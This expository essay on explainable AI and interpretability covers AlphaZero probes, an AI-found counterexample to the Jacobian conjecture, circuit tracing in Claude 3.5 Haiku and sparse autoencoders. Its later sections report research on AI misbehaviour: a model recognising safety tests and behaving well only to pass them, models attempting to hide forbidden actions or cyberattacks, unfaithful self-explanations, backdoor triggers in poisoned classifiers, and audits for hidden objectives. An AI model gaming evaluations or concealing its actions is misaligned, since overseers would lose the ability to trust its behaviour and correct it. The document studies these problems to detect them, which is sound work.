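Explanations have improved decisions in some experiments, though the design of an experiment can exaggerate the benefit. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* (2024) reports such an improvement, but its participants saw only correct advice from the AI. Anything that made them follow the advice more often would therefore have made them more accurate, so the experiment could not detect over-reliance.

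A more convincing example from DARPA's programme concerns poisoned classifiers, which an attacker has trained to give wrong answers whenever an image contains a secret trigger, such as a coloured patch. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University built a tool that produces altered images to help the user guess the trigger. The user doesn't have to trust this explanation, because they can add the suspected trigger to other images and see whether the classifier makes mistakes. Turek reports that people with this tool did better than the best automated detectors available in September 2020.

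This suggests that explanations are most useful when they make a difficult answer easy to check. If a program reports that 8,633 is not a prime number because it is 89 × 97, anyone can confirm the answer with one multiplication, without knowing how the program found it. Highlighting the digits that most influenced the program would not help anyone check the answer. Baer and colleagues cite several studies in which explanations reduced over-reliance, so the effect seen with Bansal's beer reviews is not inevitable.

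Many of the decisions people most want explained cannot be checked this way. A loan officer can confirm that an applicant's debt is 55% of her credit limit, but if the bank refuses the loan, it never finds out whether she would have repaid it. An explanation can help the officer catch a wrong figure in the file, but to know how far to trust the forecast, the officer needs the model's record on similar applicants who did receive loans.

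## AlphaZero and AI-written proofs: learning from systems that surpass experts

A loan officer can compare a model's forecast with her own judgement. But AlphaZero, a program that DeepMind introduced in 2017, plays chess so much better than people that even a world champion may not see why one of its moves is good. Earlier chess programs relied on knowledge that people had written into them, but AlphaZero learned only by playing against itself. It may therefore use ideas that no human player has had, so an explanation of the program might teach people something new about chess.

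AlphaZero combines a neural network with a search. For any position, the network estimates the likely result of the game and gives each possible move a probability. The search uses these estimates to explore promising lines of play and pick a move. The network then learns to predict the moves that the search picked and the results of the games. The network's internal numbers start out random, and AlphaZero's play improves over about a million training steps.

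### Finding human ideas in the network

In *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (2021), McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues used *linear probes* to look for human chess concepts inside the network. A linear probe is a simple model trained to predict a named concept from a network's internal activity. Many of the concepts came from Stockfish 8, a conventional chess program that gives separate scores to king safety, piece mobility and other aspects of a position. The researchers added 116 of their own, such as whether a player can capture the opponent's queen.

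For a concept with a numerical score, a probe is a weighted sum:

estimated score = constant + weight 1 × activity 1 + weight 2 × activity 2 + …

Each of the network's 20 main layers produces 16,384 activity values. The researchers wanted a weak probe because a powerful one might compute the concept itself rather than detect it in the network. They therefore penalised large weights when training the probe, which left most of its weights at zero. They trained each probe on up to 100,000 positions from human games and tested it on others. They repeated this for every layer and for many stages of AlphaZero's training to learn where and when a concept appears in the network.

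They scored the probes by *r*², which is 1 for perfect estimates and 0 for a probe no better than always guessing the average. For Stockfish's overall position score, *r*² exceeded 0.75 from the tenth layer onwards once the network had trained for 64,000 steps. Many concepts became much easier to read at around 32,000 steps, when AlphaZero's choice of opening moves was also changing quickly. A second training run gave very similar results. The threat of checkmate on the opponent's next move became easier to read from layer to layer, which suggests that the network looks at least one move ahead before the search begins. Other concepts, such as the balance of material, were clearest in the early layers and then faded, perhaps because later layers use them to calculate something else.

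The probes failed on some concepts, many of them about pawns. The penalty on weights may partly explain this, because a position usually has more pawns than other pieces to keep track of. In 12 positions the probe erred by rating White's chances far higher than Stockfish did, and in all of them White could take Black's queen. Stockfish's scoring function can ignore such captures because its search plays them out, whereas AlphaZero's network apparently accounts for them.

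The main weakness of a probe is that it shows only that information is present in the network, not that the network uses it. All of these concepts can be calculated from the board, so in a sense the information is there from the start, and a successful probe shows that the network has put it in a form that is easy to read. A probe may also detect something other than the intended concept. If players who have castled usually have safe kings, a probe for king safety could succeed by detecting castling. McGrath and colleagues acknowledge that their method measures correlation. To find out whether the network uses a concept, researchers have to change the relevant activity and see whether the move changes, much as DeGrave's team edited X-rays. This is also difficult, because an artificial change can produce activity unlike any that occurred in training.

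### Teaching grandmasters what AlphaZero learned

A probe can find only concepts that someone has already named. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023, published in PNAS in 2025), Schut, Tomašev and colleagues searched for concepts that human games lack. They used positions where a stronger and a weaker version of AlphaZero disagreed about the best move. In each position, AlphaZero's search selects one line of play over several worse ones. The researchers assumed that a concept explains this choice, and looked for a short list of weights that makes the weighted sum of the network's activity higher at every step of the selected line than in the worse lines. For plans that avoid something, they looked for a lower sum.

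Many of the candidates applied to only one position or represented ideas that people already had, so the researchers filtered them twice. They first tested whether each concept was teachable. They took an earlier version of AlphaZero that rarely chose the same moves as the finished version in positions illustrating the concept. They trained this student on the finished version's moves in some of those positions and tested it on others. The concept passed if the student improved on the new positions by more than a student trained on random positions from AlphaZero's games. This stage removed 97.6% of the candidates.

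The researchers then compared the network's activity on 17,184 positions each from AlphaZero's games and human games. They kept a concept only if patterns of activity from AlphaZero's games could reconstruct it more accurately than patterns from human games. This removed 27.1% of the remaining concepts, leaving fewer than 2% of the original candidates. A concept that passed was unusual compared with those human games, but some player may still have thought of it.

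Schut and colleagues also tested whether the weights found by their method correspond to something the network uses. When they strengthened the matching activity, the network solved more puzzles on the same theme. McGrath's probes could not provide this kind of evidence, although the test used strategic themes that players already knew rather than the new concepts.

Four grandmasters took part in the final experiment: Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave. Each tried to find the best move in puzzles on three or four concepts, with four puzzles per concept. They then studied AlphaZero's preferred lines for those puzzles and attempted new puzzles on the same concepts. The table converts the published percentages into numbers of puzzles.

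| Grandmaster | Correct before study | Correct after study |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 16 |

In one puzzle, a grandmaster moved a bishop straight to a natural square. AlphaZero first used the bishop to provoke a pawn move that weakened Black's defences, then moved it to the same square. In one possible continuation, White gives up the queen for a knight and a bishop and still stands better, but only because of that weakness. The grandmaster called AlphaZero's move "clever". This grandmaster had solved none of the four puzzles on that concept beforehand, and afterwards solved two of four new ones. Another grandmaster found AlphaZero's move in a puzzle about valuing space over material, but missed it in a later puzzle on the same concept.

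All four grandmasters improved, and their total rose from 13 to 24 correct answers out of 52. But the sample is very small, and the fourth grandmaster improved by only one puzzle. The new puzzles may also have been easier. No comparison group studied AlphaZero's lines for unrelated positions, so some of the gain could come from practice or getting used to AlphaZero's style. The experiment is better evidence that such teaching is possible than of how well it works. It also counted an answer as correct only if it matched AlphaZero's move, and nobody has proved that those moves are the best.

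### A counterexample that anyone can check

In mathematics, people can sometimes prove that an AI system's answer is right without knowing how the system found it. The *Jacobian conjecture* concerns maps that turn several numbers into the same number of new ones using only addition, subtraction and multiplication. A map's Jacobian determinant at a point measures how much the map stretches or shrinks small regions nearby. If the determinant is not zero, inputs very close to that point all have different outputs. According to the conjecture, if the determinant is the same non-zero number everywhere, another map of the same kind can reverse the first. No two inputs could then share an output, even if they were far apart.

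On 20 July 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that the conjecture is false in a post on X so casual that Monash Lens' *‘hello there the jacobian conjecture is false thanx’* used it as a headline. He had found a counterexample with Fable 5, Anthropic's language model. It turns *x*, *y* and *z* into these three numbers:

1. (1 + xy)³z + y²(1 + xy)(4 + 3xy)
2. y + 3x(1 + xy)²z + 3xy²(4 + 3xy)
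3. 2x − 3x²y − x³z

A routine but longer calculation shows that the determinant is −2 everywhere. The table shows that two different inputs nevertheless have the same output.

| Output | Input (0, 0, −1/4) | Input (1, −3/2, 13/2) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1/4 + 0 = −1/4 | −13/16 + 9/16 = −1/4 |
| 2 | 0 + 0 + 0 = 0 | −3/2 + 39/8 − 27/8 = 0 |
| 3 | 0 − 0 − 0 = 0 | 2 + 9/2 − 13/2 = 0 |

This map has no inverse, because an inverse would have to turn (−1/4, 0, 0) back into both inputs. Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026) confirmed the result in *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture* using Isabelle, a program that checks every step of a proof. Others had posted checks in Lean, a similar program, on the day of the announcement.

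None of this explains why such a map exists. For the determinant to be constant, more than a thousand terms have to cancel, far more than there are coefficients to adjust. In *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026), a post on his blog What's new, the mathematician Terence Tao called this apparent coincidence a "miracle" and worked through a geometric explanation that makes it much less mysterious.

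The explanation starts with multiplying a linear expression by a quadratic one. For example, (t − 1)(t − 2)(t − 3) could be the product of a quadratic and any one of t − 1, t − 2 or t − 3. The product alone doesn't determine which of these three pairs produced it. Once a further condition has fixed how the factors are scaled, knowing that the root of the linear factor is close to 1 is enough to recover the pair. Multiplication is therefore reversible among nearby inputs but not overall, as a counterexample requires. A third input, (−1, 3/2, 13/2), also has the output (−1/4, 0, 0), and the three inputs correspond to the three choices of linear factor.

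The pairs form a space with too many dimensions, so Tao takes a three-dimensional slice of it. For the right kind of slice, three ordinary coordinates happen to describe every point, and the map in those coordinates is essentially Fable's. Tao can verify this step by calculation, but says he has no fully satisfactory geometric reason for it. His explanation came from studying the map rather than Fable, so it does not show how the model found the counterexample.

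### Solving a problem and understanding it

The counterexample is short enough to check by hand, but a long AI-written proof might pass a computer's checks without anyone understanding it. In *Mathematics in the age of AI*, Tao (2026) reports that a website for problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős holds dozens of AI-generated proofs, including many that no expert has agreed to vouch for. He suggests that authors should publish a result only if they can give a clear, expert-level talk about it, and he considers a proof incomplete if nobody can explain it, even if a computer has verified it.

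Tao also warns that a polished proof can be hard to learn from. Human authors tend to signal difficulty, for example with an unusually careful step or an apologetic remark, and readers use these signals to judge where to slow down. AI-written proofs often explain trivial steps at length and treat the new idea too briefly. Human authors can also describe their false starts, whereas current AI tools reveal little about how they solved a problem. The survey *From Solvers to Research* (2026) notes a similar problem in computer-checked mathematics, where code that passes the checker may still be too hard to read or reuse.

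In September 2026, Tao and 24 other winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, signed a declaration that he posted as *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (2026). They accept that AI can now solve major problems, but argue that solving problems was always a tool and a proxy for understanding. Solving a famous problem used to be a good measure of understanding because it required new ideas, which other mathematicians then spent years simplifying and teaching. If AI companies produce solutions faster than people can absorb them, the number of solved problems will no longer measure how much people understand.

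Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, replied in Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026) that these objections will not hold up over time. He agrees that the value of mathematics lies in understanding, but thinks what counts as understanding changes. Some human proofs already run to thousands of pages, more than any one mathematician can fully absorb, and interpreting what an AI system produces may likewise take a community.

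The Jacobian case gives both sides some support. Tao posted his explanation the day after the announcement, so an unexplained answer can lead quickly to understanding. But he and others had to work out the explanation themselves, and it concerned only three lines of algebra about a famous problem. People would put much less effort into explaining hundreds of long proofs about obscure problems.

### Explaining a system, explaining its output and certifying its output

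The counterexample raises three separate questions: how Fable found the map (explaining the system), why the map has its strange properties (explaining the output), and whether it really is a counterexample (certifying the output). Mathematicians have certified the map and mostly explained its properties, but how Fable found it remains largely unknown. The table covers the same questions for other cases.

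| Output | Explaining the system | Explaining the output | Certifying the output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fable's map | How did the model find it? | Why do so many terms cancel? | Calculate the determinant and compare outputs |
| AlphaZero's move | What did the network and search compute? | Why is the move strong? | Possible if someone can work through every reply |
| Diagnosis of a collapsed lung | Did the network respond to the chest drain? | What in the X-ray indicates leaked air? | No proof, though another test may settle the case |
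| Loan refusal | Which inputs raised the estimated risk? | Why would this applicant fail to repay? | Impossible, because she never receives the loan |

To certify an output, people need an exact statement of what would make it correct and a way to check it without trusting the system that produced it. Mathematics often provides both, and so do some programming tasks, where engineers can prove that code meets a precise specification. In chess, a player can verify a forced checkmate by working through every defence, but most positions have too many continuations to check. The evidence that AlphaZero's other moves are good comes mainly from how often it wins.

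In medicine, lending and sentencing, a system's output can rarely be certified as correct when someone has to decide. Validation can show that a diagnostic network is usually right, but not that it is right about a particular patient. No one can check at sentencing whether a forecast that a defendant will reoffend is right, and people disagree about what makes a sentence correct even when they agree on the facts.

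Once an output is certified, people can accept it without an explanation of the system that produced it. Fable's map would disprove the conjecture even if Fable had found it by a lucky guess. But if a network diagnosed a collapsed lung by detecting a chest drain, a doctor would have good reason to doubt its next diagnosis. The demand to explain a system is therefore strongest where nobody can check its outputs one by one.

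### When an explanation is evidence about the world

Scientists often explain a model hoping to learn about what it predicts. Oh and Jin (2026), in *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models*, argue that an accurate model and a faithful explanation are not enough for this, because the explanation describes only the model, which may reach its predictions differently from how nature produces the outcomes.

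This remains true even if the model and the explanation are perfect. Suppose a machine adds up the whole numbers from 1 to *n*, one at a time, and a model predicts the total by calculating n × (n + 1) ÷ 2. For *n* = 100, both give 5,050, and the model is never wrong. A faithful explanation of the model would describe multiplication and division, which the machine never does. A more detailed explanation, such as a complete account of a network's circuits, would only describe the model more precisely.

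In one real example, the pneumonia model predicted deaths well and its curves accurately showed how it made its predictions, but only medical knowledge from outside the model showed that asthma does not protect people. Oh and Jin list several kinds of outside evidence that could support a claim about the world, including independent theory, comparisons with systems whose workings are known, and experiments on the phenomenon itself.

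An explanation needs less than this to count as a hypothesis worth investigating. Oh and Jin require only that someone could test it on the phenomenon. A scientist with no theory could therefore use an explanation to decide which experiment to run first. But showing what causes what takes the experiment itself, not a more accurate model or a more faithful explanation. At the semiconductor factory, the decision tree only suggested which variables to control, and the later rise in good wafers was the evidence that they mattered.

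This kind of test is unusually easy in chess. If a concept from AlphaZero helps grandmasters find stronger moves in new positions, it is useful knowledge about chess, even if they learned something slightly different from what the network computes. By contrast, a biologist who finds an unfamiliar pattern inside an accurate disease model has to find or create the same pattern in living tissue, and then see whether changing it changes the disease.

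## Tracing computations inside Claude 3.5 Haiku

A linear probe can show that AlphaZero's network contains a concept such as king safety, but not what the network does with it. Researchers at Anthropic tried to follow whole computations, from question to answer, inside Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small language model the company released in October 2024. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) presents the results.

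A language model reads text as a series of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts one new token at a time. Anthropic has every weight in Claude 3.5 Haiku and can record every multiplication behind a prediction, so the model is opaque to its researchers only because it is so complex. Training, rather than the company's engineers, set the weights, and Anthropic writes in *Tracing the Thoughts of a Large Language Model* that the strategies they encode "arrive inscrutable to us".

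### From neurons to features

Each layer of the model contains neurons, small units that add up weighted inputs and pass on a number. Many neurons seem to respond to unrelated things, which makes it hard to understand the model by labeling each one. *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (Cammarata, 2026) describes a famous example from an image model, a neuron that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars.

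The usual explanation is *superposition*, in which a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept a combination of neurons. In this invented example, four neurons represent six concepts.

| Concept | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Neuron 3 | Neuron 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Car | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Piano | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Tree | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Bridge | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
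| Apple | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Neuron 1 is active for cats, cars and pianos, so it can't identify any of them alone, but neurons 1 and 2 together indicate a cat. The code fails when several concepts appear at once, because a cat and an apple activate all four neurons, and so do a car and a bridge. Superposition therefore works only if concepts are *sparse*, meaning that few are present at a time.

A *sparse autoencoder* is a second network that learns a table like this one from recordings of the first network's activity. For each feature, it calculates

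feature = max(0, constant + weight 1 × neuron 1 + weight 2 × neuron 2 + …)

With a constant of −1, weights of 1 on neurons 1 and 2, and weights of 0 on the others, the result is 1 for a cat and 0 for each of the other five concepts. The autoencoder then rebuilds the original activity by adding up the patterns of the active features. Training rewards an accurate copy made from few features, but it doesn't specify which concepts the features should represent. Researchers name a feature afterwards by reading the texts that activate it, and they can get the name wrong.

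Anthropic used a variant called a *transcoder*, which learns to predict the output of a layer of neurons from the layer's input. The transcoder's features can therefore replace the neurons in the calculation. The transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku had 30 million features. *Circuit Tracing* (2025), a companion paper, describes transcoders in detail.

### From features to a circuit

To explain one answer, the researchers build a *replacement model* for that prompt and trace the answer through it:

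1. They swap the model's neurons for the transcoder's features. They copy the attention patterns, which control how information moves between tokens, from the original model.
2. The features reproduce the neurons' output imperfectly, so the researchers add *error nodes* that supply whatever is missing.
3. They calculate how strongly each active feature raises or lowers later features and the final answer.
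4. They delete the features and links that contribute little, and group features with related meanings by hand.

The result is an *attribution graph*, a diagram of the circuit that led to the answer. For example, Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". In the graph, features for Dallas activate features for Texas. The word "capital" activates features that push the model to name a capital city, and these combine with the Texas features to produce "Austin". The graph also contains a direct path from Dallas to Austin, so the model seems to reason in two steps and use a memorised association at the same time.

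The graph describes the replacement model, so it is only a hypothesis about Claude. To test it, the researchers changed the activity of these features in Claude itself.

| Change inside Claude 3.5 Haiku | What the model then wrote |
|---|---|
| None | Austin |
| Suppress the Dallas features | Capitals of other states |
| Suppress the features for naming a capital | Words that are not capitals |
| Replace the Texas features with California features | Sacramento |

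The California features came from a separate prompt about Oakland. The last result is strong evidence because the model wrote the specific word that the hypothesis predicted. DeGrave's team had edited the input X-rays, but here the researchers changed an intermediate step that appears in neither the prompt nor the answer.

### How the model adds 36 and 59

Claude 3.5 Haiku can add two-digit numbers without writing out any steps. To find out how, the researchers recorded the activity of its features on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. On a chart of the results, a feature that responds to the size of the sum shows up as a diagonal band, while one that responds to last digits shows up as a regular grid of dots.

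For 36 + 59, the graph contains two paths that run in parallel.

| Path | What the features respond to | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Size | A number near 36 plus a number near 60 | The sum is near 92 |
| Last digit | A number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 | The sum ends in 5 |

The model combines its estimate of 92 with the last digit, 5, to get 95. The estimate is slightly wrong, but the answer is still correct because 95 is the closest number to 92 that ends in 5. The last-digit path works like a memorised table of one-digit sums, which many people also use, though few people estimate the total separately.

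When the researchers asked the model how it had got the answer, it described the method taught in schools, which is to add 6 and 9 to get 15, carry the 1, then add the tens. They traced the answer 95 again in this longer exchange and found the same features as before. The explanation is therefore plausible but unfaithful, because it doesn't describe how the model computed the answer. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that the model learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training data, a different process from the one by which it learned to add. Lipton worried about the same mismatch in the game-playing system whose explanations imitated human players. Lindsey and colleagues found related mismatches in the longer reasoning that models write before an answer.

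The feature for adding 6 and 9 is also active in texts that don't ask for a sum. One text cites volume 36 of the journal *Polymer* and stops just before the year. Volume 1 came out in 1960, so volume 36 came out in 1959 + 36 = 1995, which is the year the model predicts. When the researchers replaced this feature with the one for 9 + 9, the prediction changed to 1998, which ends in 8, as 9 + 9 does. The 6 + 9 feature was also active in a table of astronomical observations, where the model had to add about 39 minutes to a start time of six minutes past the hour.

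These tests are good evidence that the model uses a last-digit feature, but they are less informative about how it recognises that a citation calls for addition. Lindsey and colleagues leave that question to future research.

### What the graphs leave out

Lindsey and colleagues found the graphs satisfying for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They chose their published examples from these successes, and say that even in these cases they captured only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. Error nodes show how much a graph leaves unexplained. If the features account for 70% of the influence on an answer, the error nodes account for the other 30%, which nobody can interpret.

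Attention is a larger gap, because the researchers copy it from the original model without explaining it. When they asked the model for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese, many of the same features were active in all three languages. The features for opposites seemed to activate the features for "large" by changing which earlier words the model attended to. The graph can't show this step, although it is central to the computation.

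The replacement model may also get the right answer by steps that the real model doesn't take. Interventions can expose this, but not every intervention is an independent test. The researchers hold activity fixed at altered values up to a chosen layer, which guarantees that effects on features before that layer agree with the graph. They therefore rely mainly on the model's final output. Some interventions also require artificially high activity. To make the model give a synonym of "small" instead of an opposite, they had to set the synonym features to six times their normal activity. As with AlphaZero, such activity may reveal little about how the network normally works.

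### More than one circuit for the same behaviour

More than one circuit may pass such tests. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025), by Maxime Méloux and colleagues, reports that several different circuits can account for the same behaviour equally well.

Suppose a network has two paths from "Dallas" to "Austin", and either is enough by itself. One researcher looks for the smallest set of parts that gives the right answer and finds the first path, while another finds the second. If either researcher switches off their path to test it, the answer stays the same and the path appears to do nothing. Both reports would be partly right, but each would miss the other path.

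*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) goes further and argues that attributions, probes, sparse autoencoders and even some causal tests can produce plausible explanations of networks whose weights are random. Adebayo's tests had found the same fault in some heat maps. The title refers to a similar false result from 2009, when neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. A standard analysis found brain regions that seemed to respond to the people's emotions, because it ran many comparisons without correcting for chance. The paper recommends treating an explanation as a statistical estimate, with a stated uncertainty, and testing it against specific alternatives.

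The Texas experiment holds up fairly well against this criticism. A random network would not produce "Sacramento" in response to the intervention, and the researchers chose their labels before they measured the effects. But the experiment shows only that the Texas features influence the answer, not that the graph contains every route to it. Other routes can exist, as the shortcut from Dallas shows.

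### Sparse autoencoders on practical tasks

Researchers at Google DeepMind spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders. They measured progress by how accurately an autoencoder reproduced a network's activity with a given number of features. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) later called this way of measuring progress a mistake. Nanda and his colleagues say they didn't know what to conclude when the error was smaller but still substantial, and that they learned much more from practical tests.

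In one test, Nanda and colleagues expected a classifier built from a few readable features to handle unfamiliar data better than an ordinary one, but it mostly didn't. Autoencoders also did poorly at removing knowledge from a model. They were more useful when researchers didn't know what to look for, and helped reveal that models represent whether they store facts about a person or thing. Nanda and colleagues think researchers who already have a question will usually do better by collecting relevant examples.

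Their main illustration comes from Anthropic's safety tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model misbehaved in 0% of cases, which was an unexpected improvement. It was much better than earlier models at recognising tests, and it behaved well to pass them. Lindsey's team used the difference in the model's activity between two contrasting prompts as a *steering vector*, a pattern associated with recognising a test. Subtracting this pattern during the tests raised the rate of misbehaviour to about 8%. Features from sparse autoencoders worked no better than this much simpler method.

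### A change of aim at two companies

*Mechanistic interpretability* is the attempt to work out a network's calculations from its internal parts. Its most ambitious goal has been to reverse-engineer whole models, as a programmer might reconstruct source code from a compiled program. In December 2025, Nanda and colleagues announced that their team had given up this goal to work on practical problems in AI safety, using a measurable task to check whether each project is succeeding.

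Nanda and colleagues give several reasons for doubting that a model can be explained completely. The errors in sparse autoencoders show no sign of going away. Networks can compensate when a researcher disables one part, which makes interventions hard to interpret. Models now write long chains of reasoning, use other software and act over many steps, so a complete explanation would have to cover far more than one predicted word. Nanda and colleagues don't rule out this goal, but they regard it as one of several approaches that might work, and want to judge it by what it achieves on practical tasks.

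Anthropic has made a similar change. Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update*, published on 3 December, that the team used to aim mainly to understand neural networks fully by breaking them into interpretable parts. The team now favours research that should help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that models have begun to misbehave in ways that need investigating, including cyberattacks on real people and systems and attempts to cover up forbidden actions. Another is that newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2, for example, is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out the steps, so people who read only its text may miss more of its reasoning.

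The newer tools are more convenient but less detailed. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) introduced the *Jacobian lens* in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. A Jacobian here is a grid of numbers showing how much each output would change if each part of the model's activity changed slightly. The lens averages these grids over many texts. If a pattern raises the score of the word "France" by 4 in one text and by 2 in another, the lens uses 3 wherever the pattern occurs. Researchers can then turn the activity at any layer into a list of words the model is ready to use, including words it never writes.

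Some positions in the texts produce very noisy numbers that distort the average. In *Circuits Updates*, Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) reduce this problem by grouping similar activity, averaging each group separately and mostly discarding the groups that give poor results. Their version more reliably detects the intermediate steps in a model's reasoning.

The lens shows concepts that are active in the model, but not the circuit that activated them. According to a summary by Anthropic, when researchers stopped Claude from using the patterns that the lens detects, it still conversed normally but lost its more advanced reasoning. Grammar, the recall of simple facts and much else must therefore depend mostly on activity that the lens does not detect.

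*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) introduces another tool, which describes a language model's internal activity in sentences. The researchers trained one copy of the model to describe a pattern of activity and a second copy to reconstruct the pattern from the description. During an audit of Claude Opus 4.6, the descriptions revealed cases where the model internally represented its situation as a test but its output didn't mention this. However, the training doesn't directly reward faithful descriptions, and the first copy may invent details, so the researchers checked the audit findings by other methods.

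### The case for understanding whole models

Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, thinks researchers may have given up too soon on interpreting individual neurons. He argues they misread the early evidence for superposition. In the last layer of InceptionV1, an older image network, almost no neurons were easy to interpret, which he attributes to faults in the network's design and weak tools for examining it. In a redesigned network of the same size, trained on the same data, 99% to 100% of the neurons in that layer were easy to interpret. He reports that researchers can now understand most neurons even in models with trillions of weights, though he presents his general conclusion as a working hypothesis.

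If he is right, researchers could study a network's own neurons instead of a replacement model. They would have no error nodes to deal with and no reason to worry that the replacement works differently from the original. Anthropic has published some support for this view. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, used single neurons to detect harmful text. The neurons did better than keyword searches, though usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

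The pseudonymous LessWrong writer testingthewaters (2026) doubts in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* that such results will hold for unusual text, such as gibberish, invented patterns or prompts designed to defeat a model's safeguards. This matters because dangerous behaviour is most likely to surprise people in unusual situations. Even if neurons were readable, the problem that Merry and colleagues raised about a regression with 10,000 variables would remain, because someone could explain every neuron correctly and still be unable to explain how millions of them combine.

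Other defenders of the ambitious goal object to judging research by its immediate usefulness. A commenter on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* points out that Newton and Darwin could not have predicted how their theories would change the world, and would have achieved less if they had worked only on plans likely to succeed within ten years. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* adds that if interpretability has to beat simpler methods on every task, the projects with the best scores will survive, whether or not they produce any understanding. Both arguments support funding some ambitious work, but they give less reason to expect it to succeed, and people who need to investigate a misbehaving model this year can't wait to find out whether it will.

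### Finding a cause and ruling one out

Partial understanding of a model can be enough to find out why it did something. Lindsey's team understood very little of Claude Sonnet 4.5, but they tested a specific suspicion by subtracting one pattern, and the misbehaviour returned. They also had to consider whether the subtraction itself had caused the misbehaviour, which researchers can check by subtracting unrelated patterns of the same size.

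Some developers train models to "unlearn" hazardous knowledge, such as how to carry out cyberattacks, and then test whether the models can still answer questions about it. Shone and Dunlap examined the models' neurons and found that most of the unlearning methods they tested appear to hide the knowledge rather than remove it. A developer who relied only on a model's answers might have thought the knowledge was gone.

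It is much harder to show that a model contains no dangerous mechanism, because the method used to look for one can miss it. Lindsey and colleagues had this problem when they studied rhyming. They often found that features for the last word of a couplet, such as "rabbit", were active before Claude 3.5 Haiku wrote the second line. When they added features for a different word in 25 poems, the line ended with that word 70% of the time, so the model clearly can plan a rhyme. But they found features for a planned word in only about half of the poems they examined. In the other half, they could not tell whether the model had not planned ahead or the transcoder had no feature for the word.

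An auditor who looks for a harmful plan and finds none may have missed one. It might be in an error node or an attention pattern, or it might appear only on prompts that nobody has tried. Auditors can measure how often their search works by testing it on models with planted objectives. Anthropic trained a model to pursue a hidden objective and asked four teams, who didn't know what it was, to investigate. If auditors find most of the objectives planted by other people, a search that finds nothing is some evidence that a model has no objective of that kind. It is weaker evidence about objectives that arise by accident in training, which may be harder to recognise.

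None of this proves that a model is safe. In an interview quoted in *Interview Neel Nanda on the race to read AI minds*, Nanda said he saw no realistic way to understand enough of a model's complexities to provide the "robust guarantees" that some people want. Developers could instead design a model to be readable from the start. He and his colleagues saw some progress on this in 2025, but no sign that it would become efficient enough for the most capable models.

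## Steerling-8B, a language model trained to be interpretable

After Claude 3.5 Haiku was trained, Anthropic's researchers had to work out what its features stood for. Developers can instead choose concepts beforehand and train a network to use them. A network with a *concept bottleneck* first estimates which concepts from a list are present in the input, then makes its prediction from those estimates alone.

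Koh and colleagues popularised this design for image classifiers in *Concept Bottleneck Models* (2020). The concepts were things people could name in a picture, such as bone spurs in an X-ray or the colour of a bird's wing. The networks were about as accurate as ordinary ones, and people could correct them. If a doctor sees that the network has wrongly detected bone spurs, she can change that value and get a new diagnosis. Engineers could also train an ordinary network to detect bone spurs alongside its diagnosis, but the diagnosis would not depend on that output, so correcting the output would not change the diagnosis.

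The disadvantage is that someone has to label the training images with the concepts as well as the right answers. *Adaptive Test-Time Intervention for Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) describes later work that uses language models to generate the concepts.

Even with good labels, a concept may not mean what its name suggests. *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* (2021) used post-hoc methods to look for the concepts in the input and found that they did not correspond to anything meaningful. Those methods have faults, which may explain part of the mismatch. Another problem is *leakage*, where a concept's value carries information about something other than the concept. Suppose a network gives bone spurs a value of 0.81 for X-rays from one hospital and 0.83 for those from another. A doctor would read both values as "probably present", but the network could use the difference to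 recognise the hospital. *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models* (2026) reports a training method that reduces leakage. Its models became steadily more accurate as the researchers replaced more of the estimated concepts with correct ones.

### Finding 33,000 concepts in ordinary text

A bird classifier needs only a short list of concepts, but a language model needs one that covers nearly everything people write about. Guide Labs, a company that builds interpretable models, released Steerling-8B, a language model with such a list, in February 2026. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), who built the model, explain how it works in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* and are the source of the figures about it.

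They made the list and labelled the training text in three steps:

1. They cut 6.6 million documents into 44 million short passages. A language model tagged each passage with words and phrases for its subject, purpose and tone.
2. They sorted the 14 million distinct tags into 80,000 clusters and discarded the incoherent ones. A language model named the rest, and merging near-duplicates left over 33,000 concepts.
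3. They trained a smaller model to recognise these concepts and used it to label about 11 billion passages of training text.

The labels are rough. When a language model rated how strongly the labelled concepts were present in new passages, the average was 2.94 out of 5, where 2 means weakly present and 3 means moderately present.

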